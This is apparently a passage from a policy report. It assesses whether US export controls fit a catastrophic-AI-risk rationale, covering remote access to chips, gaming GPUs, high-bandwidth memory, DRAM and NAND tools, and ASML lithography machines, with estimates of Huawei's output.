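The rule does take quantity into account, as a safety rule would, but its threshold is low. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) estimates that 12 million TPP is about 758 H100s or 223 B300s. On the earlier assumptions, 758 H100s would take almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than 50 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶. The reporting threshold in Biden's order was over 130 times higher than the rule's. BIS could defend the lower threshold by arguing that customers can split their work among several providers, and that developers use smaller clusters for experiments and for running finished models. Those are good reasons to require reports at 758 H100s and above, but weaker reasons to refuse access.

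BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) comes closer to a safety rationale than the October 2022 rule did. It warns that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyber attacks. It also mentions conventional weapons, espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation, and presents all of these as threats from military and intelligence activity. None of its examples is a system that escapes human control. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, saying they do not pose the same threat. A safety rule would make the same exemption and probably add others for work such as weather forecasting.

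The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the controls since 2022 as part of an economic and military struggle with China. The new rule fits that description better than it fits a fear of AI itself, because it does not cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company could still rent an equivalent cluster in Texas.

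The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had asked Congress for the power to restrict remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill that would grant it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore finds it unclear whether BIS has authority to impose every part of the rule.

### Two bills in the defence act

By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Maggie Eastland in Business Standard. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

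The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-generation chips, including the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. The time limit suits a safety rationale because frontier chips become outdated. Banning only one generation suits it less well, since a buyer can replace each B200 with two or three H200s. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, had earlier promoted a bill with a commercial aim, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips.

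The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The safety rationale for tracking is that it helps enforce other controls, since it prevents nothing dangerous by itself. Without tracking, a buyer could easily evade a limit on quantity by combining many small shipments into one large cluster.

An industry group that includes Nvidia called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since decided to require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's software, which can track processors for government audits. A location signal would show officials that a chip had moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, but not what anyone was training on it.

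### Has denial slowed Chinese developers?

Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones. In a 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found about 75 percent of the total performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Chinese chip production has not closed the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, they would have filled little more than one cluster of the size calculated above.

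In an article defending the controls, Asia Society reports that SMIC's 5 nm-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and yields about a third as many working chips. It adds that Chinese companies lack enough high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, had to limit new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 percent of their earlier daily level because demand overwhelmed its servers.

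That shortage is real, but Asia Society uses it mainly to argue that American companies can win customers around the world before Chinese ones catch up. A company without enough compute to serve all its customers may still have enough to train one dangerous model, particularly if it prioritizes training over sales, so the evidence about training matters more for a safety rationale.

Smuggling has weakened the controls by an unknown amount. American prosecutors brought a $2.5 billion case involving the server maker Supermicro, and Asia Society concludes from it that smugglers can defeat the present system by relabelling boxes in a rented warehouse. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The patterns suggest that developers trained these models on Blackwell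 chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

Smuggled chips nonetheless appear to be scarce, judging by their price. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack has jumped to $2.8 million. Buyers would not pay so much if smugglers could easily meet demand. Downing also reports that Nvidia set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese business, which would make rentals scarcer for Chinese customers too. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

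Chinese models lag American ones by less than the gap in compute might suggest. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Export controls may not explain the whole lag, since money, talent and data also differ. The delay formula given earlier produces about seven months if a developer has half as much compute and efficiency triples every year, and nearly the same if it has a tenth as much compute and efficiency improves sixtyfold every year. The evidence is consistent with the controls causing a delay of several months, but does not establish that they did.

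### What a few months are worth

A delay that is short by the standards of industrial policy could prevent many deaths if people used it well. Suppose an American laboratory discovers that its new model can help an amateur make a pathogen. It can restrict access to the model and warn the government. If a Chinese company releases an equally capable open-weight model seven months later, nobody can recall the copies. But during those seven months, companies that sell synthetic DNA could tighten their screening, health agencies could stockpile tests and protective equipment, and software companies could repair flaws that the American model had found.

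A seven-month lead could also become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research, because a developer seven months behind would be further behind in capability. The leading governments would then have fewer developers to supervise and fewer parties to include in an agreement.

The leading developer builds the first model at any new level of danger, and for several years that developer has been an American company. If the greatest risk is that such a model escapes human control, denying chips to the developer in second place doesn't prevent it. The extra time this gives the leader would help only if the leader spent it on safety. A company that used its lead to train a still more powerful model would increase the danger.

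Denying chips to Chinese developers also does not necessarily reduce the world's supply of compute. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If she is right, the rule moves compute from Chinese developers to others, which reduces catastrophic AI risk only if the others are more careful.

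Gaining a few months therefore helps most against misuse by third parties, when defenders have specific work to do and a government makes them do it. It helps little against loss of control at the leading laboratory. The protection against misuse is enough to justify some restriction on accelerators.

### Data-centre accelerators

Accelerators are clearly used to train and run the AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, and denying them to China probably delays those systems there by months. There is no public figure for the share of accelerator use that goes to frontier AI, but it must depend on the size of the order. A buyer of 100,000 accelerators is very likely to train or run advanced models, while a buyer of eight cannot train one. Officials can therefore leave most unrelated users alone by basing restrictions on the number of chips ordered.

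Requiring a licence for large accumulations of accelerators would be less restrictive than a national ban. Officials would set a fixed limit, raise it as frontier AI advances, and inspect what the buyer trains. This works only where they can inspect, and the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China. If that continues, refusing large orders may be the only reliable check there. That difficulty would not justify refusing to sell a hospital one server, unless officials could show that small orders were being combined into clusters on a scale that tracking could not prevent.

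American policy has been inconsistent, as the reversal on the H200 shows. The safety rationale supports limiting large quantities of data-centre accelerators and tracking their location to enforce the limits, but not using a per-chip threshold as the only test.

### Gaming chips

A fast graphics card for video games can exceed the threshold for accelerators, as Nvidia's RTX 4090 does with a TPP of about 5,285. BIS has treated such cards more leniently, allowing exporters to send cards with a TPP above 4,800 to China under a licence exception after notifying it, provided the manufacturer did not design or market them for data centres. The law firm Akin Gump pointed out in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* that BIS had not clarified what "designed or marketed" meant.

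Based only on total processing performance (TPP), a developer would need nearly half a million RTX 4090s to match 160,000 H100s. In practice it would need more, because gaming cards lack the fast direct connections that let data-centre chips work as one machine. Running a trained model is easier, since a one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 42 such cards. A government could hardly stop a determined buyer from getting 42 gaming cards when shops sell millions of them.

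A ban on gaming chips would do substantial harm to other users. If one card in fifty went to frontier AI, the ban would take 49 cards from players, designers and small businesses for each one it kept from frontier AI. A safety rationale does not support restricting ordinary sales of these chips, but it could support checks on bulk orders and on cards that a manufacturer has adapted for data centres. Nvidia has planned one such product for China, the B30, which would use its workstation technology, ordinary graphics memory and connections between several chips.

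### Cloud access

A company that rents out accelerators keeps possession of them, can record how much each customer uses, and can end the service. None of that is possible after a sale to a buyer whom officials cannot inspect. A government worried only about catastrophe might therefore prefer Chinese companies to rent compute in well-supervised data centres rather than own it.

Supervision of remote access would have to work against customers who try to evade it. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training from signals such as power and network use with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings. Researchers have not systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. A customer could also divide a large job among providers that don't share records. Officials would need identity checks, a common register of large users, the power to stop a training run,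 and help from foreign governments.

A requirement to report large rentals and obtain a licence for very large ones does better on the first four questions than a general refusal, because it addresses the clusters that matter and leaves other customers alone. The November rule could work this way, since BIS decides each application separately and could attach conditions on use. If BIS refused nearly every application above 758 H100s, the rule would effectively ban much ordinary computing by Chinese companies, which the safety rationale would not support.

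The rule does worse on consistency, because a safety rule for cloud access would apply to a data centre in Texas as well as one in Norway. The government has revoked the order that required cloud companies to report their largest clusters, which weakens the possible defence that it can supervise data centres at home.

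## High-bandwidth memory and ordinary memory

A country that cannot buy enough accelerators can try to make its own, which requires memory as well as processors. Memory companies sell three main products. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes mostly into accelerators and supercomputers. Ordinary DRAM is the working memory of phones, computers and cars, and NAND flash stores their files when the power is off. American rules restrict sales to China of HBM and of tools for making all three products, although only HBM has a close link to dangerous AI.

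### How HBM feeds an accelerator

HBM starts as ordinary-looking DRAM dies, the separate pieces of silicon on a wafer. The manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It then thins the dies and bonds them in a stack on a base die that communicates with the processor. A packaging plant places the stack next to the processor on an interposer, a sheet of silicon that carries thousands of tiny wires. Ordinary memory connects to the processor through a circuit board, with far fewer wires. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip.

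Bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, matters most when a model writes its answer. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. For a single user, the limit is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

Huawei sells its Ascend 950 accelerator in two versions with the same processor. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second and the 950DT has 4 terabytes per second. A model of 160 billion parameters that occupies 80 gigabytes and uses every parameter for every token could produce at most 20 tokens per second for a single user on the 950PR and 50 on the 950DT. The processor could do the arithmetic for about 6,250 tokens per second, so in either version it would spend over 99 percent of its time waiting for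 data from memory. Operators reduce the idle time by serving many users at once, but each conversation adds its own data for the chip to read.

Training involves more arithmetic per memory read than writing answers does, because the chip processes many tokens together. But during training, the chip also has to store intermediate results and read them back when it adjusts the model. Slow memory therefore makes a chip worse at both training and writing answers, especially writing answers.

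### What the United States restricted in 2024

The control on HBM is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It covers stacks with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A 100-square-millimetre stack exceeds the threshold if it delivers more than 200 gigabytes per second. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. BIS divided bandwidth by area so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

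HBM that a manufacturer has already joined to a processor is exempt, because the thresholds for accelerators apply to the combined product. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly took advantage of this exemption. According to Grunewald and Akula, the companies attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it.

A licence exception also covers stacks with a density below 3.3. Officials told CSIS they intended it for HBM2, a generation introduced in 2016. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* requires the chip's designer to buy the memory directly, the supplier to ship it straight to the packaging plant, and the finished chip to stay below the accelerator thresholds. Unless the plant belongs to an American or allied company, it must send the finished chips back to the supplier,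 which counts the stacks in them. If more than 1 percent are missing, the supplier must resolve the discrepancy before shipping more memory.

BIS also placed China-wide restrictions on sales of two kinds of etching machine used in stacking. One cuts the holes for through-silicon vias, and the control applies if the holes are at least ten times as deep as they are wide and the machine meets limits on speed and evenness. BIS believed these figures described advanced packaging, not older products. The other removes silicon from the back of a wafer to expose the filled holes. Many tools for making the DRAM dies themselves fall under the looser rules for equipment that older factories also use.

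BIS gave reasons closer to catastrophic AI risk than those it gave in October 2022. It warned that advanced AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyber attacks. It listed these dangers alongside military and surveillance uses, and also wanted to slow China's efforts to make its own AI chips.

### Does HBM limit Huawei's output?

Huawei needs both processor dies and memory, and by 2025 memory looked scarcer. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and that at most 20,000 of those would be needed to make millions of Ascend dies. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* relays a related SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei had access to enough dies for 805,000 Ascend 910C accelerators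 a year, but not enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them.

Stockpiling delayed the control's effect. Grunewald and Akula count 13 million Samsung stacks bought before the control took effect, 7 million of them in the month between its announcement and enforcement. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million was enough for about 1.6 million accelerators. SemiAnalysis's estimate is slightly lower, at 11.4 million stacks. Partly because of these stockpiles, Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, four times the maximum that Kessler of BIS had given Congress.

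For 2026, Epoch AI modelled each source of memory separately and arrived at about 1.5 million accelerators:

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Estimated units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory of the kind used in phones, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

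The smuggling figures are the least reliable. Epoch AI treated unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors as sales of smuggled HBM and estimated the quantity from an assumed price, a method it calls highly speculative. The first row is also open to dispute. Epoch AI inferred the 950PR's memory type from the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* says a Huawei card based on the chip has 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer. If it has a large undisclosed supplier, the shortage is less severe than in Epoch AI's model.

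The most likely supplier is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker. By September 2026 it had begun making small quantities of HBM3E for Chinese chip designers to test. SK Hynix and Samsung brought that generation to market in 2024. In October, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's output was usable. Tom's Hardware puts SK Hynix's figure at about 70 percent and reports that CXMT's chips performed more like the previous generation in tests.

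Those yields cast doubt on an earlier, higher estimate. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula guessed that Chinese companies would produce enough HBM that year for 600,000 accelerators. That would take about 7 million stacks, assuming eight per accelerator and a 70 percent success rate in packaging. They called their figures highly uncertain. Epoch AI's 240,000 units need only four stacks each, or about a million in all.

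Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei may have enough Chinese HBM for about 240,000 accelerators a year, although it could get processors for perhaps 800,000. The shortfall is roughly half a million a year, but the two figures are for different chip models. Prices are consistent with a shortage. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the price of the 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000, though a general rise in memory prices could have contributed.

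The shortfall bears on catastrophic AI risk if it prevents dangerous training runs. Each 950DT does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, so 240,000 of them equal about 120,000 H100s, fewer than the 160,000 needed to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. With the stockpile, smuggled HBM and slower memory included, Huawei's 2026 output equals 880,000 H100s on paper, more than enough for such a run. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM alone to support about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. The control therefore delays large-scale training on Chinese-made chips by a year or two at most, and the stockpile has already offset part of that delay. The control may do more to limit how many copies of a finished model Chinese companies can run, because running a model depends heavily on bandwidth.

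### Ordinary memory during a shortage

Nearly everyone who buys electronics buys ordinary memory. CXMT had 9.5 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures quoted by Tom's Hardware. Counterpoint Research put the share at 7 percent, according to The Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*. CXMT is the fourth-largest producer by either estimate. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main NAND maker, had 14 percent of world NAND revenue in the first quarter. In the second quarter, it sold more NAND in China than Samsung did.

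Both companies grew during a severe shortage. Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that DRAM costs rose by 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, largely because manufacturers had moved production to HBM for AI. CXMT's gross margin on its main business reached 85 percent in the first half of 2026. CXMT has three factories, each with a capacity of about 100,000 wafers a month, and its planned factories could raise the total above 600,000.

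Restrictions on tools would mostly prevent that growth, and buyers everywhere would pay higher prices as a result. If customers buy 3 percent less DRAM whenever the price rises by 10 percent, for example, withholding 5 percent of world supply would raise prices by about 17 percent. Because DRAM is a commodity, the increase would affect hospitals and carmakers as well as AI companies, even those that never bought a Chinese chip.

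The American definition of "advanced" memory does little to distinguish these buyers from AI developers. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), DRAM counts as advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it exceeds a density limit. NAND counts as advanced if it has 128 layers or more, the same threshold as in 2022. Most of YMTC's output has 160 or 232 layers, so it meets this definition even when it is used to store personal photos.

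### Can a DRAM factory be separated from an HBM factory?

There is a serious argument that controls cannot separate HBM from ordinary memory. HBM consists of DRAM dies, so a company that makes good DRAM already has much of what it needs to make HBM. CXMT makes its HBM3 with one of its existing DRAM processes, and its profits on ordinary memory can pay for HBM lines. Analysts cited by Epoch AI expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030, while the share of its wafers going to HBM rises from 9 percent in 2026 to more than 30 percent. Together, these changes would increase its HBM capacity tenfold. Grunewald and Akula would therefore restrict CXMT's access to tools generally, including by putting the company on the Entity List.

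CXMT currently has plenty of DRAM but very little HBM. Wccftech, a technology news site, identifies the equipment that turns DRAM into HBM as a major constraint and reports that Beijing has pushed for looser rules on it. Stacking is difficult because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack has a 90 percent chance of surviving assembly, 28 percent of the stacks will work. At 97 percent per layer, 69 percent will. CXMT has not published its yields or explained its losses, but a similar error rate would be enough to explain the gap between it and SK Hynix.

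Restrictions on stacking tools can therefore limit HBM production without limiting production of ordinary DRAM, but the current ones have large gaps. Epoch AI lists the machines that bond wafers, cut them into dies and check their alignment as free of export controls. It lists even the machines that etch through-silicon vias as only partly controlled, with Lam Research's restricted and Tokyo Electron's unrestricted. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis which found that CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

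A government that finds its controls on stacking tools too weak could either close the gaps in them or restrict all DRAM production. If HBM used 9 percent of CXMT's wafers, the broader restriction would remove about ten wafers of other products for every wafer of HBM. At 30 percent, it would remove a little over two. The argument for a broad restriction would therefore become stronger if CXMT converted its factories as analysts expect, but closing the gaps would still do less harm.

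Huawei's 950PR uses slower memory and may not need stacking tools at all, so restricting those tools might not stop its production. If Epoch AI is right, 750,000 of these accelerators contain 96 million gigabytes of ordinary memory, about as much as 8 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. Phone makers buy the same kind of memory in far larger quantities. To keep it from Huawei, a government would have to restrict an ordinary consumer product, even though the accelerators Huawei makes with it are poorly suited to writing long answers.

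### South Korea's stake

Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM, and Samsung was Huawei's main supplier before the control. Chinese companies probably bought over $1 billion worth of stacks in the final month. The Korean companies lost a good customer but have had little trouble finding others. SK Hynix said on its earnings call for the third quarter of 2026 that demand was "overwhelming supply", and both companies have made large supply agreements with OpenAI, according to IEEE ComSoc.

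Their factories in China are a larger concern. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. Tom's Hardware counts these among the companies' biggest plants. Country-wide controls on tools also apply to Korean-owned factories in China unless Washington makes an exception, so the companies need American permission to modernise them. Broad restrictions on DRAM and NAND tools could leave all three factories out of date, even if none makes anything for an accelerator.

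The same restrictions would also weaken CXMT and YMTC, which have been taking market share from South Korean memory makers. The South Korean government therefore has commercial reasons, unrelated to AI catastrophe, both to support and to oppose tighter rules on ordinary memory.

### Four separate verdicts

HBM does well on the first three questions, since it is essential to the best accelerators, a lack of it reduces Huawei's output, and few other products contain it. A ban on bare stacks also affects fewer harmless buyers than a ban on accelerators, because only companies that make or package chips can use a bare stack, while a hospital may want a server with accelerators in it. The licence exception already exempts some harmless products, and officials could extend it to newer HBM on the same conditions.

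The weak point of the HBM control is its consistency with the rules on finished accelerators. Under the January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers case by case whether to let China have accelerators with up to 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which is more than Huawei's 950DT has. It would be odd to refuse China the memory but sell it a better chip containing that memory. BIS could reply that officials can count American accelerators and stop selling them, but can't count Huawei's or stop their sale. This reply works if the government also sets a fixed limit on the American chips. The safety rationale therefore supports the HBM control as a supplement to limits on accelerators, for as long as those limits remain in place.

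The case for restricting equipment depends on how much of each tool's use is for HBM. Machines that etch through-silicon vias qualify, and allied governments would have a safety reason to restrict their own companies' versions. The case is weaker for machines that grind and cut wafers, which have many other uses. Hybrid bonders, which join copper pads directly, fall in between. They may become necessary for later generations of HBM, but YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for NAND, and Huawei plans to use it in phone chips. Licensing hybrid bonders according to what the buyer makes would therefore be better than banning their sale to China.

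The safety rationale could support a condition in equipment licences that forbids HBM production, but not restrictions on DRAM production in general. Officials could inspect factories where China allows it. Where it refuses, they could still watch for purchases of stacking tools, which a factory making only ordinary DRAM has little reason to buy in quantity.

The case for restricting NAND is the weakest. Data centres use it to store training data and copies of models, but laptops use it too, and its speed is not what limits accelerators. YMTC could use its skill in bonding wafers in a future HBM project, but it already has that skill, and Samsung licensed its bonding patents in February 2025. YMTC has also earmarked about half the output of its third factory in Wuhan for DRAM. If it began stacking that DRAM into HBM, officials could restrict the stacking tools for that line without restricting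 its NAND production.

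## Lithography machines: extreme-ultraviolet and deep-ultraviolet

Huawei needs processor dies as well as memory, and its suppliers print those dies with lithography machines. Restricting these machines can therefore support limits on accelerators. The case for restricting a particular machine depends on how much it would add to China's supply of accelerators and on what else its owner would make with it. Both vary widely among ASML's machines.

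| Machine | Light | Smallest feature | Main products | Sales to China as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 nm | about 10 nm | The most advanced processors and DRAM | Withheld since 2019 |
| Newer immersion DUV (2000i and later) | 193 nm, through water | about 36 nm | Advanced chips | Dutch licence needed since 2023 |
| Older immersion DUV (1970i and 1980i) | 193 nm, through water | about 36 nm | 28 nm chips, memory, some 7 nm chips | Dutch licence needed since 2024 |
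| Dry DUV | 193 or 248 nm | 52 nm or more | Older chips, coarse layers of newer ones | No Dutch licence needed for the machine type |

The feature sizes follow from the formula in the Dutch regulation. They are theoretical limits, and factories work slightly above them.

### Extreme-ultraviolet machines

An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, which then emit light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors. Chipmakers use EUV for the finest layers of their most advanced chips. Factories that make mature chips, such as those for cars and washing machines, don't need it, so withholding it does them almost no harm. Withholding it does affect phones and laptops, since their best processors also depend on EUV. A Chinese phone company that relies on Chinese factories can still make phones, but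 with slower or more expensive processors.

Without EUV, Chinese factories have trouble making transistors any smaller. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says in a Hindustan Times article that they "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Smaller transistors let a designer fit more computing into each die and use less electricity per calculation. China can partly compensate with more dies and more power stations, so the ban makes Chinese compute scarcer and more expensive but doesn't set a fixed limit on it.

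A ban on selling EUV machines to China takes years to affect its supply of AI chips. After a machine arrives, a factory has to install it, develop a manufacturing process around it and raise the yield before it can make enough chips to fill a data centre. If the Netherlands allowed sales tomorrow, China's supply of accelerators in 2027 would hardly change, but its supply in 2031 might be much larger. The ban therefore matters little to someone who expects the main danger within two years, but a lot to someone who expects it in the 2030s. One reason to keep the ban despite uncertainty about when the danger will come is that a machine can work for decades and ASML can't take it back after selling it.

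China is trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If either date is right, China will have gone without EUV for about a decade after the Dutch began withholding it. That delay is much longer than the few months that limits on accelerators seem to have caused, but it is a delay in getting cheaper and denser chips, not in any particular AI model.

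### Two generations of immersion machine

An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and only some have very fine patterns. Factories print the coarser layers with dry DUV machines. A ban on dry machines would therefore obstruct the production of AI chips, but also of nearly every other kind of chip.

Immersion machines are harder to judge. They all have the same theoretical resolution, and the newer models differ mainly in how accurately they place one pattern on top of another. ASML rates the overlay error of its 2000i at 1.4 nm and its 1980i at 1.6 nm. The Dutch limit of 1.50 nm therefore covered the 2000i but not the 1980i, which the Dutch government added to its controls in 2024.

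A 0.2 nm difference in machine precision, roughly the width of an atom, doesn't determine whether a machine can make AI chips or only car chips. TSMC began producing 7 nm chips in volume in 2018 without EUV, using immersion machines from the same generation as the 1980i. Older machines can therefore make 7 nm chips, though lower precision makes it harder.

### How repeated exposures reach 7 nanometres

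The name "7 nm" no longer measures any part of a chip. In TSMC's first 7 nm process, the closest wires were about 40 nm apart from centre to centre. An immersion machine's smallest line and smallest gap are each about 36 nm wide, so in one exposure it can't print lines closer than about 72 nm. A factory can halve the distance as follows:

1. It prints parallel lines 80 nm apart.
2. It coats them with a thin film that covers their tops and sides.
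3. It etches the film off every flat surface, which leaves a thin wall on each side of each line.
4. It removes the original lines. Two walls now stand where each line stood, and the walls are 40 nm apart.
5. It etches the pattern of walls into the material below.
6. It exposes the wafer again, often more than once, to cut the long lines into the separate pieces that the circuit needs.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 reduces the distance to 20 nm. Deposition and etching machines carry out most of this process, which is why American officials restricted them to make multi-patterning harder.

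The walls form in the right place automatically, but the cuts do not. For irregular patterns, the factory instead divides the pattern among several masks and prints each in turn. These exposures must line up accurately. Suppose a factory prints every second wire in one exposure and the rest in another, with 20 nm gaps between them. If the second exposure lands 4 nm to one side, half of the gaps shrink to 16 nm and the other half grow to 24 nm. A larger error can make neighbouring wires touch.

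Each added step can also ruin a die. Industry insiders quoted by the Hindustan Times put the yield of advanced chips made this way in China at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent. If a die went through 35 immersion exposures and the losses were spread evenly, a 40 percent yield would mean losing about 2.6 percent of dies at each exposure, and an 80 percent yield would mean losing about 0.6 percent. Small improvements at each step would therefore raise the overall yield considerably, and Chinese factories may well make them.

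Accelerator makers can also afford low yields. Suppose a finished wafer costs $10,000 and holds 80 dies. Each good die costs about $156 at 80 percent yield and about $312 at 40 percent. Huawei's 910C contains two dies, so the lower yield adds roughly $300 to an accelerator that sells for more than $15,000. A company making cheap phones would care about that difference much more than Huawei's AI customers do.

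### How few machines Huawei needs

China has bought many more DUV machines than its AI chips require. The following is arithmetic, not a measurement of any factory. It assumes dies of about 665 square millimetres, the size reported for Huawei's Ascend 910B, on standard wafers 300 millimetres across. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

dies per wafer ≈ (π × 150² ÷ 665) − (π × 300 ÷ √(2 × 665)) ≈ 106 − 26 = 80

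The second term removes the incomplete dies at the edge. At 40 percent yield, 32 of the 80 dies work, and a million good dies take about 31,000 wafers a year. If each wafer needs 35 immersion exposures,

exposures per year ≈ 31,000 × 35 ≈ 1.1 million

ASML rates the 1980i at about 275 wafers per hour. At an average of half that speed, to allow for maintenance and pattern changes, one machine would complete about 1.2 million wafer exposures a year. It could do the immersion work for a million dies, enough for half a million 910Cs.

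Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, according to an estimate in the Hindustan Times, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Making the 1.5 million accelerators Huawei is estimated to produce in 2026 would occupy about three of these machines, assuming each accelerator contains two dies. Processing 45,000 wafers a month, SMIC's entire estimated capacity for advanced chips, would occupy about 16.

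The inputs could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. Making ten million dies a year, at 30 percent yield and 60 exposures per wafer, would still need only about 21 machines. But the comparison with 340 is too generous, because the estimate does not separate immersion machines from dry ones, and some of the immersion machines are probably not precise enough for 7 nm. Manufacturers of phone processors and memory also need the more precise machines. A factory can't easily pool machines that belong to different companies in different cities, and it also needs deposition, etching and inspection equipment. Even if only one machine in five were suitable, China would have 68, several times what SMIC's advanced lines would use.

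A ban on sales therefore mostly affects chips unrelated to AI. If advanced production used 16 of 340 machines, or about 5 percent, a proportional cut would take about 20 machines from other work for each one it took from advanced chips. The real ratio would probably be higher, because a Chinese government short of machines would assign the best ones to Huawei and make car-chip makers wait.

The ban would also do little to limit AI chips as long as the installed machines kept running. Huawei is already short of memory for its processor dies, so one more immersion machine would probably not lead to more accelerators. The ban could matter later, as old machines wear out or if China tries to increase its output many times over, but by then Chinese toolmakers may have replacements.

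### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, sponsored the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026). Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the Senate version (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026).

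The sponsors of both bills wrote that AI and other uses of advanced computing are "transforming military affairs and the balance of power". They wanted to close gaps in the existing controls and create "a level global playing field" for toolmakers. Neither group mentioned engineered pathogens or AI systems that escape human control. The version that Baumgartner offered in committee later that month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), bars officials from using a waiver in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones. That condition protects American toolmakers' business and is unrelated to catastrophic AI risk.

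Under every version of the bills, the United States would apply two main kinds of control and ask its allies to adopt them. The first covers equipment sent anywhere in China. As introduced, the bills listed every immersion DUV machine, as well as tools for through-silicon vias, cobalt deposition and cryogenic etching. The House sponsors specified that the list applied "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The list thus combined stacking tools, which are closely linked to AI through HBM, with machines used mostly for mature chips.

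The April substitute replaced that list with American control numbers and required officials to disregard one technical limit in the entry for lithography machines. The limit appears to be the one for overlay. If so, the substitute still covers all immersion machines. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) also describes immersion lithography as covered. Factories that foreign companies already own in China are exempt, including Samsung's and SK Hynix's.

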